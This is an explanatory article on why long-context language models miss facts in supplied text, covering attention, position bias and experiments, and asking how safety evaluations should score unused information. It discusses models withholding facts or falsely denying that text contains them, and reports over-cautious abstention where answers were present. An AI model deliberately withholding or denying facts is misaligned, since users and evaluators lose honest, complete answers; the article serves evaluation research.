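# Retrieval failures in long-context language models, and whether safety evaluations should count unused information as errors

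## How a fact gets from the supplied text into an answer

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer questions, and people now ask them about contracts, medical records and whole technical archives that they supply. Sometimes the answer ignores a fact that the text plainly contains, which makes the assistant less reliable in everyday use. It also makes safety evaluations, the tests developers and outside bodies use to judge whether a model is honest or dangerous, harder to interpret, because a model that overlooked a fact can give the same answer as one that withheld it.

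In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer keeps a 300-page product file, and one line on page 212 records that batch 14 failed its pressure test. An employee uploads the file to an assistant and asks whether batch 14 can ship. The file alone is enough to show that it can't. But the assistant has to get that fact from page 212 into its reply, and it can lose the fact at several points.

### Tokens and the context window

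Before a model processes its input, software splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Rare words are more likely to be split than common ones. In an example from Cook's *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four. In ordinary English, 100 tokens is about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

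The context window is all the text a model can take into account at one moment, and its size is measured in tokens. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text from which the model learned. The input, the answer and any reasoning the model writes before answering must all fit in the window.

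A model may have learned the boiling point of ethanol in training, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the supplied text. It can't have learned about batch 14 that way. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) likewise uses invented facts about fictional characters, planted in Balzac's novels, so that a correct answer has to come from the supplied text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for the company's flagship model, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, at most 922,000 of them for input, and Anthropic lists a million for its current Claude models. Whether a 300-page file fits depends on how many tokens each page takes. Anthropic estimates 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text per PDF page, or 450,000 to 900,000 for the file. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, a help page for business customers, equates 128,000 tokens with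 roughly 200 pages, which would put the file under 200,000. If the file is 450,000 tokens, it fits easily in the largest windows, and the line about the pressure test, at perhaps ten tokens, is one part in 45,000 of it.

### Attention

Being in the window only puts the line within reach. Its content still has to travel to the place where the model is composing the reply, and it does so by attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built a model around this operation, the Transformer, and the large language models of today descend from it. Their formula is:

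Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. These are roughly like a library search term, a catalogue entry and the content of a book. The model compares the query at its current position with the key of every token up to that point. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products (QKᵀ in the formula), so a closer match gives a higher score. It then divides each score by the square root of dₖ, the length of the query and key lists, because long lists would otherwise produce very large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected of hampering training. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model multiplies each value by its weight and sums the results.

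Suppose there were only three tokens: one from the failure line with a score of 2, one from a neighbouring line about batch 13 with a score of 1, and one from the packaging instructions with a score of 0. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the output comes from the failure line. In the real file, the weights of hundreds of thousands of tokens must add up to 1, so a relevant passage's influence can be diluted.

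The Transformer processes each position separately between rounds of attention, so a line on page 212 can affect a word in the reply only through attention. The original model ran eight attention operations in parallel, each with its own way of computing queries and keys, and stacked six layers of them, so no single attention weight shows that the model "found" the line.

The model then writes one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again to produce the next one. Once it has written "Yes", it has to continue a reply that begins with "Yes".

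### Four steps from the file to the reply

For sorting failures it helps to cut the process into steps:

1. The fact is in the context window when the model answers.
2. The model locates it, meaning that attention gives the passage enough weight for its content to reach the computation of the answer.
3. The model applies it to the question.
4. The model states it in the answer.

Dividing the process into locating a fact and applying it is more a way to classify failures than a description of how the model works. Both steps happen in the same stack of layers, with no sharp boundary between them.

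The model that answers may not have the whole file in its window, even if the file would fit in another model's window. According to OpenAI's June 2026 help page (the company warns that such details change), ChatGPT Enterprise put only the first 110,000 tokens of a longer single document into the window and sent the rest to a search index. At 1,500 tokens a page, the cut falls around page 73. Page 212 then reaches the model only if a search retrieves it, and the GPT-series models on that service ran one search per question. A search for "batch 14" would probably find the line, but a search for "shipping approval" might not.

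Facts can also be lost during long conversations. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that when the context window is nearly full, the app asks Claude to summarize the conversation so far and then replaces the conversation with the summary. This process, called compaction, may drop details. If the employee spent the morning on other questions about the file, the assistant may have only a summary that doesn't mention a pressure test when it gets the question about batch 14. The test result is then lost information, meaning that someone supplied it but it is no longer in the context window when the model acts. The page that the search index never returned can be treated as lost information for practical purposes, although it was never in the window.

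A retrieval failure occurs when the relevant line is in the context window but the model doesn't locate it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models can "access and use" information in their input. One of its tasks surrounds the one document that holds the answer with distractors, texts that resemble the relevant passage but do not answer the question. In a product file, the distractors for a question about batch 14's pressure test could be entries showing that batches 13 and 15 passed their pressure tests and that batch 14 passed its leak test.

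A use failure happens one step later, when the model finds the line but does not apply it. Such a model might correctly report that batch 14 failed the pressure test when asked about the result, but still tell the employee that the batch can ship, because the shipping question requires a further inference from the failed test to the decision. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili score the two abilities separately, as literal extraction (reproducing a fact that appears verbatim in the text) and logical inference (drawing a conclusion that the facts in the text support).

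Unused information is relevant information that is in the context window but does not shape the answer, because of either a retrieval failure or a use failure. Lost information falls outside this definition, and the difference matters when assigning responsibility for a mistake. Upload rules are part of the harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, tools and memory, so it would be odd to blame the model for a page that the harness never passed on. Responsibility is less clear with compaction, since the harness triggers it but the model writes the summary.

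The fourth step can fail even when the first three succeed, so that the model leaves the fact out of its answer. This is sometimes harmless, as when an employee demands a one-word answer and gets "No" without the reason. In other cases, the reader doesn't learn a relevant fact that the model has.

### Five answers about batch 14

| Kind of answer | What the employee might read | What defines it |
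|---|---|---|
| Correct use | "No. Batch 14 failed its pressure test (page 212)." | The fact shapes the answer |
| False denial | "The file contains no failed tests for batch 14, so it can ship." | The answer denies that the text contains something it does contain |
| Silent omission | "Yes. The materials certificate and the packaging approval for batch 14 are in order." | The answer leaves the fact out without denying it, and there is no sign that the model registered it |
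| Withholding | "Yes. The materials certificate and the packaging approval for batch 14 are in order." | The model registered the fact and left it out, so that the reader does not learn it |
| Abstention | "I could not establish from the file whether batch 14 passed all its tests. Please check the test log." | The answer leaves the question open and admits it |

Some answers fit more than one row. OpenAI offers its business customers a sample instruction for the model to reply "No information found." whenever it cannot find the answer in the document. Taken literally, the reply is an abstention because it only reports the result of the search. Most employees would probably read it as a statement about the file, which makes it a false denial if the answer is there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested a similar instruction, which told models to admit ignorance if the answer was not in the text.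 They used the term "safety tax" for the accuracy lost when the instruction leads a model to refuse to give facts that are present.

### Why the words do not settle the cause

The table deliberately uses the same sentence for silent omission and withholding. The two differ in what happened before the model wrote the sentence, so the employee, who sees only the sentence, can't tell them apart.

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, the assistant should by default not mislead people by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". OpenAI counts this as lying by omission. A failed pressure test would certainly change the employee's understanding, so whether leaving it out is a lie depends on whether the assistant did so deliberately, which nobody can tell from the reply. False denials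 raise the same difficulty, because a false statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the speaker believes.

The *Model Spec* includes a case in which the assistant should answer as if it did not know something, because both a straightforward answer and a refusal would reveal protected information. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely unlikely in normal use, but an assistant that follows this rule well produces the same text it would have produced if it had never found the information.

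The wording of a reply can hint at whether the model left out a fact deliberately. If a table in the file lists four tests for batch 14, and the reply names the three passes but omits the failure, that looks like deliberate selection. The evidence is weak, because a model whose attention happened to favour the passes would write the same reply.

The reasoning that many models write before they answer is a more promising place to look, but the employee usually can't see it. OpenAI notes that these reasoning tokens do not appear as answer text. Asking the assistant afterwards whether it had noticed the line doesn't help much either. In the ordinary case that Anthropic documents, the interface strips out the reasoning from earlier turns to save room when the user asks a new question. If the assistant then replies "I overlooked it", it is drawing on the file and the visible conversation rather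 than recalling what happened the first time.

### The scoring question

An evaluator in the employee's place has written the file and planted the line. If she has also checked what the harness put into the context window, and not just what she uploaded, she knows that the fact was available but not whether the model registered it. When the assistant answers that batch 14 can ship, she has to decide whether to count this as an error in a safety evaluation.

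The simple argument for counting unused information as an error is that the assistant had everything it needed and still gave an unsafe answer. A faulty batch does the same damage whatever happened inside the model. However, many safety evaluations claim to measure something more specific than whether answers are good. If an honesty test deducts a point for every missed line, it scores a model that reads carelessly as dishonest, and a developer can raise the score by improving retrieval without making the model any more honest. But a rule that excuses every omission that might have been a miss also excuses a model that withholds information, and the better the model hides that it registered the fact, the higher it scores.

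People who disagree about whether safety evaluations should count unused information as errors can still agree on everything that happened with batch 14. Much of their disagreement is about whether the score is meant to support a claim that the model is honest, about the harm its answers do, or about what it can do.

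## How attention misses a relevant passage

Attention weights add up to 1, so every other token in the product file reduces the share left for the line about batch 14. Whether the line still gets enough weight to affect the answer depends on how well it matches the question, how much other text there is, and how closely that text resembles the line. Its position in the file can matter too.

### Dilution

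The simplest case has one relevant token and N others that all have the same score, s. The relevant token scores higher by a gap g. Softmax then gives it a weight of

e^(s+g) / (e^(s+g) + N · e^s) = e^g / (e^g + N)

The shared score s cancels, so the weight depends only on the gap g and the number of rivals N. With a gap of 10, e^g is about 22,000. Against 1,000 rivals, the relevant token gets a weight of about 0.96. Against 1,000,000, it gets about 0.02, although its score and its rivals' scores are unchanged. To restore the weight to 0.96, e^g must grow by the same factor of 1,000 as N did, so the gap must widen by ln 1,000, about 6.9, to 16.9.

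In some ways, a real model is less prone to missing a passage than the formula implies. The formula covers a single attention operation, or head. A model runs many heads in every layer, so a passage that one head misses can reach the answer through another. A fact also usually spans several tokens, whose weights add up.

The example's least realistic assumption is that all rival tokens score equally. An ordinary rival adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, but a rival that scores as high as the relevant token adds 22,000, so it draws as much attention as 22,000 tokens of neutral text. Text similar to the relevant passage interferes more than neutral text because it produces similar keys, and a score measures how well a key matches the query. A query for batch 14's pressure test will match "batch 13 passed its pressure test" in most respects and the packaging instructions in almost none.

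### The strongest rival

When scores vary, a longer text is also more likely to contain a rival that scores very high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They draw the scores of N rivals independently from a bell curve with spread σ and cap the relevant item's score at γ. They also assume that once the item's weight drops below some threshold, the model is right no more often than a base rate a₀, such as the accuracy of guessing.

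Suppose the threshold is one half. A single rival that scores above γ is then enough to push the relevant item below it, so the item survives only if all N rivals stay under γ. If each does so with probability p, all of them do with probability p^N, and

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · p^N

If each rival has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring too high, the probability that none does, p^N, is about 0.90 for 100 rivals, 0.37 for 1,000 and close to zero for 10,000. To keep accuracy steady, γ has to rise with N at least in proportion to σ√(2 ln N). This is slower than the ln N growth in the equal-rivals case because the bound includes only the strongest rival and leaves out the combined weight of the rest.

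N is the number of other items that could plausibly score near the relevant one, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens. A particular pressure test would be easier to find in a 300-page file where it is the only one than in a 30-page file with 200 of them. The theorem is a simplified model, as Ghaffari and colleagues acknowledge, because real scores aren't independent and real models have more than one attention head.

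### Whether neutral text costs anything

Under the formula, neutral text takes little attention from the relevant passage when the gap between their scores is wide, and much more when it is narrow. This may explain why two experiments get seemingly opposite results.

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on an extended version of the needle test, which hides a known fact in long filler text and asks for it. They did the study for Chroma, which works on retrieval for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The filler was either essays by the investor Paul Graham or scientific papers. For each kind, they wrote one question and eight needles that answered it, some worded more like the question than others. They ran every combination at eight input lengths and eleven positions. At short lengths, the models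 did well even when the needle's wording was less like the question's. Performance fell as the filler grew, and it fell faster for needles that resembled the question less.

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found that adding neutral text had little or no effect on how accurately models retrieved a fact. Each test text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", surrounded by random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and ended by asking for that code in the same words. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) kept its accuracy between 0.96 and 1.00 up to 32,000 tokens. Three other small models did the same up to 4,000 tokens, while a fifth fell to 0.91 at about 2,000.

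Liu's question repeats the planted sentence almost word for word, so the gap should be about as wide as possible. Chroma's loosely worded needles would have a narrower gap, so the same amount of filler would hurt retrieval more. Performance also declines faster with length on NoLiMa, a benchmark that removes shared words between question and fact. This way of reconciling the results is plausible but not established, because nobody measured the gap in Chroma's models. If it is right, the employee's question is hard, because "can batch 14 ship?" shares little more than the batch number with a line about a pressure test.

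The number of rival passages does not fully explain Chroma's data. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the filler's sentences without changing any of them. Hong and colleagues had expected a needle to stand out more in coherent prose, and they do not propose a mechanism for the opposite result.

### Text that resembles the answer

Hong and colleagues tested distractors with a needle that models usually found, which described the best writing advice from a college classmate. They added sentences that each changed a detail, such as one giving a professor's advice and another giving the classmate's worst advice. Adding one of these sentences lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further. The drop grew as the input got longer, and some distractors consistently did more harm than others.

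That design still lets total length vary. Ghaffari and colleagues fixed it at 300 records, or roughly 20,000 tokens, and changed only what the other records contained. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated, and also when they came from the same domain but described a different attribute. When the other records used the same template as the right record but described different entities, Claude's accuracy fell to 0.889 and GPT-4.1's fell to 0.967. Only Claude's drop of 11 percentage points was statistically significant (95% interval, 3 to 22 points). A third model, Gemma 3, seemed to do worse, but its service rejected 96% of the calls.

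Shared names did less harm than shared templates. When the other records described people with the same surname as the right one, Claude's score returned to 1.000 and GPT-4.1's to 0.983, perhaps because the first name was enough to tell them apart. In the product file, a failure would therefore be easier to miss in a uniform test log, where every batch has an identically worded entry, than in a page of loosely related prose.

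Liu measured the largest effect. When sentences in the same template ("The secret code of the ... is ...") replaced the neutral filler, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Almost all of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the river. Without such sentences, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, but with at least one it fell to between 0.25 and 0.52, depending on the model.

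Some of this drop reflects questions that had no determinable answer, rather than a failure to find the fact. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7305, nothing in the setup marks either as true, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The longest texts contained about 50 contradictory codes on average. Interference also seems to contribute to the drop. With one contradiction in a text of 2,048 tokens, the Qwen model's probability for the planted code was typically about a quarter of what it was without surrounding text, whereas an even split between the two codes would have halved it. Still, an evaluator who plants two incompatible test results for batch 14 is testing how a model handles contradictions, and shouldn't count the "wrong" choice as unused information.

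The three groups of researchers agree that text resembling the answer does more harm than unrelated text of the same length. They disagree about text that shares only a template with the answer, which caused the largest drop in the experiments by Ghaffari and colleagues and almost none in Liu's. Length may explain the difference. Liu could measure the effect of template-only text in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, a tenth of the length that Ghaffari and colleagues used, because Liu's longer texts always contained a contradiction as well.

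The prediction that accuracy keeps falling as competing passages accumulate has weaker support. Ghaffari and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a fact hidden in a novel among decoys with different values. The model was right 10 times out of 10 with 100 surrounding sentences, and 8 times out of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000. The drop could easily be chance, and the theorem suggests that accuracy should have kept falling after 300 sentences. The curve they fitted has a floor of 78%, far above what guessing would achieve with several decoys.

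Every wrong answer GPT-4o gave was one of the decoys, so the model was picking up text that was there instead of inventing values. In Chroma's tests with distractors, GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer.

Hong and colleagues found the same caution when they tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. They gave each model either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, and the gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they abstained. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it couldn't determine this because the chat history did not provide the dates. The history did contain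 them, so while abstaining on the number of days, the model also falsely denied that the dates were there.

### Retrieval heads

Dilution happens separately in each head. In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues found that a small fraction of a model's heads copy information from the context into the answer, and named them retrieval heads. When they switched these heads off, models failed needle tests, but switching off the same number of other heads at random did little harm. If this is right, a model can miss a fact even when most of its heads are working normally, because its retrieval heads attended to something else.

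Liu later used a related method to check whether attention predicts errors. For each model, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the planted sentence when nothing surrounded it, then tracked their average attention to that sentence in longer texts. Depending on the model, this average was 0.51 to 0.77 in the short text and 0.17 to 0.31 among competing sentences. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this average accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while the logarithm of the text's length accounted for 2% to 8%.

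In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the right answer lost almost nothing until attention to the sentence fell to about 0.35, and then the loss rose steeply. The model could lose half its usual attention to the fact without consequence. Such a threshold would make misses hard to predict from a few successful trials, since a model just above it looks as reliable as one far above it.

Liu did not change the attention directly to see whether answers changed with it, so the result is a correlation. When no sentence contradicts the planted one, the correlation is weak, with attention explaining only 2% to 10% of the variation, though the losses are also small. All five models have at most 3 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the attention heads of a current flagship model behave this way.

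### Rotary position encoding

A match between a query and a key, as described so far, is the same whether ten tokens or ten thousand lie between them. Models need some way to represent order, and many use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It takes the numbers in each query and key two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since query and key both turn, the match between them depends on the distance between the two tokens, m. Each pair contributes a term of the form

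a · cos(ωm + φ)

in which the content of the two tokens fixes a and φ, and ω is the speed at which that pair turns. The attention score is the sum of these terms.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. In a setup like that of the Llama 3 models, with 64 pairs and 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,200 full turns over the whole text and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. Two arrows that line up at distance 0 point in nearly opposite directions at distance 3 in the fastest pair, but in the slowest pair they still almost line up at the far end of the text.

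*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) derives two kinds of failure from this. In a semantic reversal, a query scores one key above another at distance zero but below it at some greater distance, although the words are the same. A head looking for failed tests might score the failure line above a packaging line when both are close, but below it when both are 40,000 tokens away. In positional insensitivity, the score changes so little from one token to the next that the head can't distinguish neighbouring positions. This would matter if the model had to read the table cell directly after the words "pressure test".

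Fast-turning pairs cause reversals, but they also separate neighbouring positions, so reducing reversals makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart, and vice versa. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, there is a text length beyond which at least one of these problems must occur in a given comparison between two keys. The proof concerns one comparison in one head, so it does not give a length at which a whole model stops working.

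They then examined Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to semantic reversal, and tasks that require finding several keys were relatively more prone to positional insensitivity. Strengthening or weakening the fast-turning pairs in selected heads raised accuracy in just under two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. The researchers tried several strengths on the same examples and reported the best results, which probably overstate what a user would gain. Still, accuracy rose while the text and the model's learned weights stayed the same, so the text alone probably doesn't explain the original errors.

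Liu offers a different kind of evidence that distance can hurt retrieval without competition. In one condition, the model could not attend to the filler, but the position numbers still counted it, which put the planted sentence up to 32,000 positions away with almost nothing visible in between. At that length, the Qwen model's accuracy was 0.48 to 0.54, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 when the filler was visible. Liu attributes the loss to position gaps that were absent from the model's training, and warns against treating it as an effect of ordinary length. The same manipulation did much less harm in a smaller Qwen model.

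### The U-shaped curve

Position bias is a change in how well a model uses a fact that depends only on where the fact stands. The best-known demonstration is from Liu and colleagues, whose *Lost in the Middle* first appeared in 2023. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. All but one were distractors, the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain the answer. The researchers then moved the answer passage up and down the list. With 20 passages, Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

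| Place of the answer passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy follows a clear U-shaped curve, high when the answer is at the start, low when it is in the middle and higher again when it is at the end. The model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% with only the right one. When the answer was in the tenth of 20 passages, it did slightly worse than with no passages. Claude-1.3's curve is much flatter, varying by about four points, and LongChat-13B's accuracy rises only slightly at the end.

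A wrong answer in this experiment could be a retrieval failure or a use failure, because the model has to both find the passage and understand it. To test retrieval alone, Liu and colleagues built a second task from pairs of random identifiers. The model is given one identifier and must return the other, which requires no interpretation. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect with up to 300 pairs, but several other models again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the input, and the lowest accuracy at any position was 45.6%.

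Putting the question before the data as well as after it almost eliminated these errors. A token can attend only to what precedes it, so when the question comes only at the end, it can't affect how the model processes the pairs. But in the Wikipedia task, repeating the question barely changed the curve. Repetition seems to help with exact matching but not with choosing among passages that are all somewhat relevant.

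### Competing explanations of the curve

One explanation is that the U-shape comes from the architecture and exists before training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives it from causal masking and residual connections. Causal masking lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so a token's own content passes through unaltered.

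A token's position affects its influence even in an untrained model with two layers and a three-token input. Each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Without residual connections, the third token's final state consists of 61% of the first token, 28% of the second and 11% of itself, because the first token contributes both directly and through the second. If each layer instead keeps half of its input and takes the other half from attention, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%, and the middle token has the least influence.

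In deeper networks the advantage of early tokens grows. For H layers without residual connections and a very long text, Chowdhury finds that the influence of a token at relative position x (0 is the start, 1 the end) is proportional to

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With three layers, a token 1% of the way into the text has about 44 times the influence of one halfway through. Chowdhury measured how strongly each input token affects the last position in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model and found the predicted U-shaped curve. Removing rotary encoding (RoPE) left the curve essentially unchanged, so RoPE can't be causing it before training. A trained version of the model kept the overall shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

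Models may instead acquire the curve from the kinds of retrieval that training rewards. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained models from scratch on lists of 64 words. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven words. Models trained on the first task recalled the list almost perfectly and tended to begin with its first items. Models trained on the second recalled the most recent words best. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together had U-shaped recall.

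Under the architectural explanation, every model with causal masking and residual connections should show a U-shaped curve, whatever its training data. If training were solely responsible, an untrained model would show no preference for any position, and changing the data would change the curve. Chowdhury found position preferences in untrained models, which contradicts a purely data-based account, at least for influence. Chowdhury also points out that influence is not the same as accuracy. In the untrained model, the boost at the end of the text applies to the very last token, but the last passage in the Wikipedia task is up to 100 tokens long and comes before the question. Something must extend that advantage to earlier tokens, and training is the obvious candidate.

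Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, come closest to separating the two explanations, because they kept the architecture fixed and varied the data. They trained small attention networks to find the label of an item among eight. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early positions, more strongly with more layers, but accuracy was not U-shaped. It became U-shaped when the answer in training was always either first or last and the network had a position encoding. Other uneven distributions of answers did not produce a U. Causal masking therefore appears to bias accuracy towards the start, while the training data determine whether a full U develops.

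Models that read the input without causal masking are consistent with this explanation. In Salvatore and colleagues' list experiments, T5, which reads text in both directions, showed no preference for the beginning. A recurrent network, an older design that reads from left to right as causally masked models do, showed a strong one. Liu and colleagues had earlier found a gap of only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst positions for Flan-UL2, which also reads in both directions, when texts were no longer than those it was trained on. On longer texts it also developed a U-shape, which the masking rule alone would not predict.

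An architectural tendency also may not survive training. In the list experiments, the larger Llama-3.2-1B learned both tasks together and still recalled nearly everything, although it now began from both the start and the end of the list. A model can therefore have the tendency and still find a fact in the middle, so evaluators can't rely on knowing the architecture instead of testing different positions.

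### Position bias in later models

The effect of position varied in later tests. *Lost in the Middle* used inputs of at most about 22,000 tokens. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long-context models, extended the analysis to 128,000 tokens and placed the fact at six evenly spaced depths. The models tested generally did best when the fact was near the end of the input, and on long inputs many did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start. In Chroma's basic needle test, Hong and colleagues found no notable difference among eleven positions. But when they asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word containing one different word, the models placed the different word most accurately when it was near the beginning.

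Similar accuracy at every position on an easy needle test is therefore weak evidence that position no longer matters. In a May 2026 audit of 11 benchmarks, one model scored 96% at 64,000 tokens when the task was at the end of the input and 8% when it was in the middle. An evaluator who always puts the task last would have recorded only the 96%. The audit moved the task rather than a single supporting fact, so the drop isn't directly comparable with the 22 points that GPT-3.5-Turbo lost between first and tenth place.

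## When the model locates the fact and still does not use it

To isolate failures to use retrieved information, researchers have to test retrieval separately and then check whether answers still get worse as the text grows. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by lengthening short problems.

### Reciting the evidence and still failing

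The researchers split each problem into the evidence and the question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with Paul Graham's essays. They invented one task, which lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. The other tasks came from established tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

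To verify retrieval, they ran the same problems separately with an instruction to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. A single difference from the original counted as a failure. In the runs that measured problem-solving, the model recited nothing first. These are the scores of two small open models, in percent, without essays and with about 30,000 tokens of them:

| Model and task | Problems solved | Text recited exactly |
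|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, variable sums | 96.0 → 11.0 | 100.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.8 → 75.5 | 99.1 → 89.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 63.2 → 39.0 | 97.0 → 97.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 57.3 → 9.7 | 100.0 → 89.2 |
| Mistral-7B, variable sums | 68.0 → 2.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 70.6 → 36.4 | 95.3 → 84.6 |
| Mistral-7B, multiple choice | 54.1 → 33.8 | 97.4 → 68.5 |
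| Mistral-7B, programming | 34.8 → 0.0 | 81.5 → 91.0 |

Llama recited the multiple-choice problems as reliably as before, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24 points. Mistral could still copy out 99% of the variable lists but almost never got the sum right. On the multiple-choice problems, Mistral's recitation fell by more than its accuracy, so those errors may be ordinary retrieval failures.

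"Perfect retrieval" overstates what even the best rows show. Reciting a list from the top means copying the next item each time, while adding three of the variables means finding three entries by name, and a model could do the first and fail at the second. The recitation also took place in a separate run, under an instruction that pointed the model to the evidence. It shows that the model could access the evidence, but not that it located the evidence while solving the problem.

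An example from Du and colleagues avoids both objections. The problem says that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46, and it asks for x3. The model answered 146. But with 25,000 space tokens before the question, it worked out that x2 is 100, then said it did not have the value of x2 and concluded that nobody could determine x3. The model had already stated that value in its reply, so its denial was false and the error was a failure to use the value.

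### Length or filler

Du and colleagues conclude that length itself lowers performance, because the drop persisted as they removed the distraction. With whitespace in place of essays, Llama's scores fell 48 points on variable sums and 20 on multiple choice. When they moved the whitespace to the front, so that the evidence came right before the question, the scores still fell 20 and 19 points. When they blocked the model from attending to the filler but kept the filler's positions in the sequence, the scores fell 50 and 21 points.

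The commercial models mostly did better with 30,000 tokens of whitespace. GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and 1 on multiple choice, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on mathematics. A Claude Sonnet model lost 68 points on multiple choice, but Du and colleagues did not verify retrieval for the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite from a long input. That drop could therefore have a different cause.

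Liu, who found that filler can damage retrieval when blocked out even if it does no damage when visible, repeated part of this experiment. Multiple-choice scores also dropped with blocked filler in two other models. Liu then compared kinds of filler in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 4,096 tokens. The model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with blocked filler, and 36.0% with whitespace, which Du and colleagues had chosen as the least distracting filler.

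On this test, Liu used no visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens, so length may still have an effect, but whitespace and blocked filler are poor evidence for one. The essay condition still shows failures of use, whether the cause was the number of tokens or their content, because accuracy fell even where the model could still recite the information.

Du and colleagues also tried a remedy: they asked the model to recite the relevant evidence, then gave it the problem again in a fresh prompt with the recited evidence and no filler. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, Mistral's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also rose without any filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain is probably unrelated to length. GPT-4o improved by at most about 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark.

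Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) had already described extracting relevant quotes before answering as a way to improve recall. The employee with the product file could apply this by first asking the model for every line about batch 14, then asking in a new conversation whether a batch with those results can ship. The method fails if the model leaves the pressure test out of the lines it extracts.

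### Reading the position from inside the model

Asking a model to recite the evidence tests what it can do on request. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead looked for signs that the model had located the evidence in the same pass that produced a wrong answer. It reused two tasks from *Lost in the Middle*, the identifier task with 100 pairs and the Wikipedia task with 30 documents, on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

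They used probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's internal numbers. For each layer, they trained a separate probe to predict which of 11 positions held the right pair or document, using the numbers at the last token of the prompt. They tested each probe on prompts that were not in its training data.

For identifiers, the probe on the best layer was almost always right, even when the model answered incorrectly or said that the information was missing. With documents, the best probe also beat the model's own answers at every position. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell".

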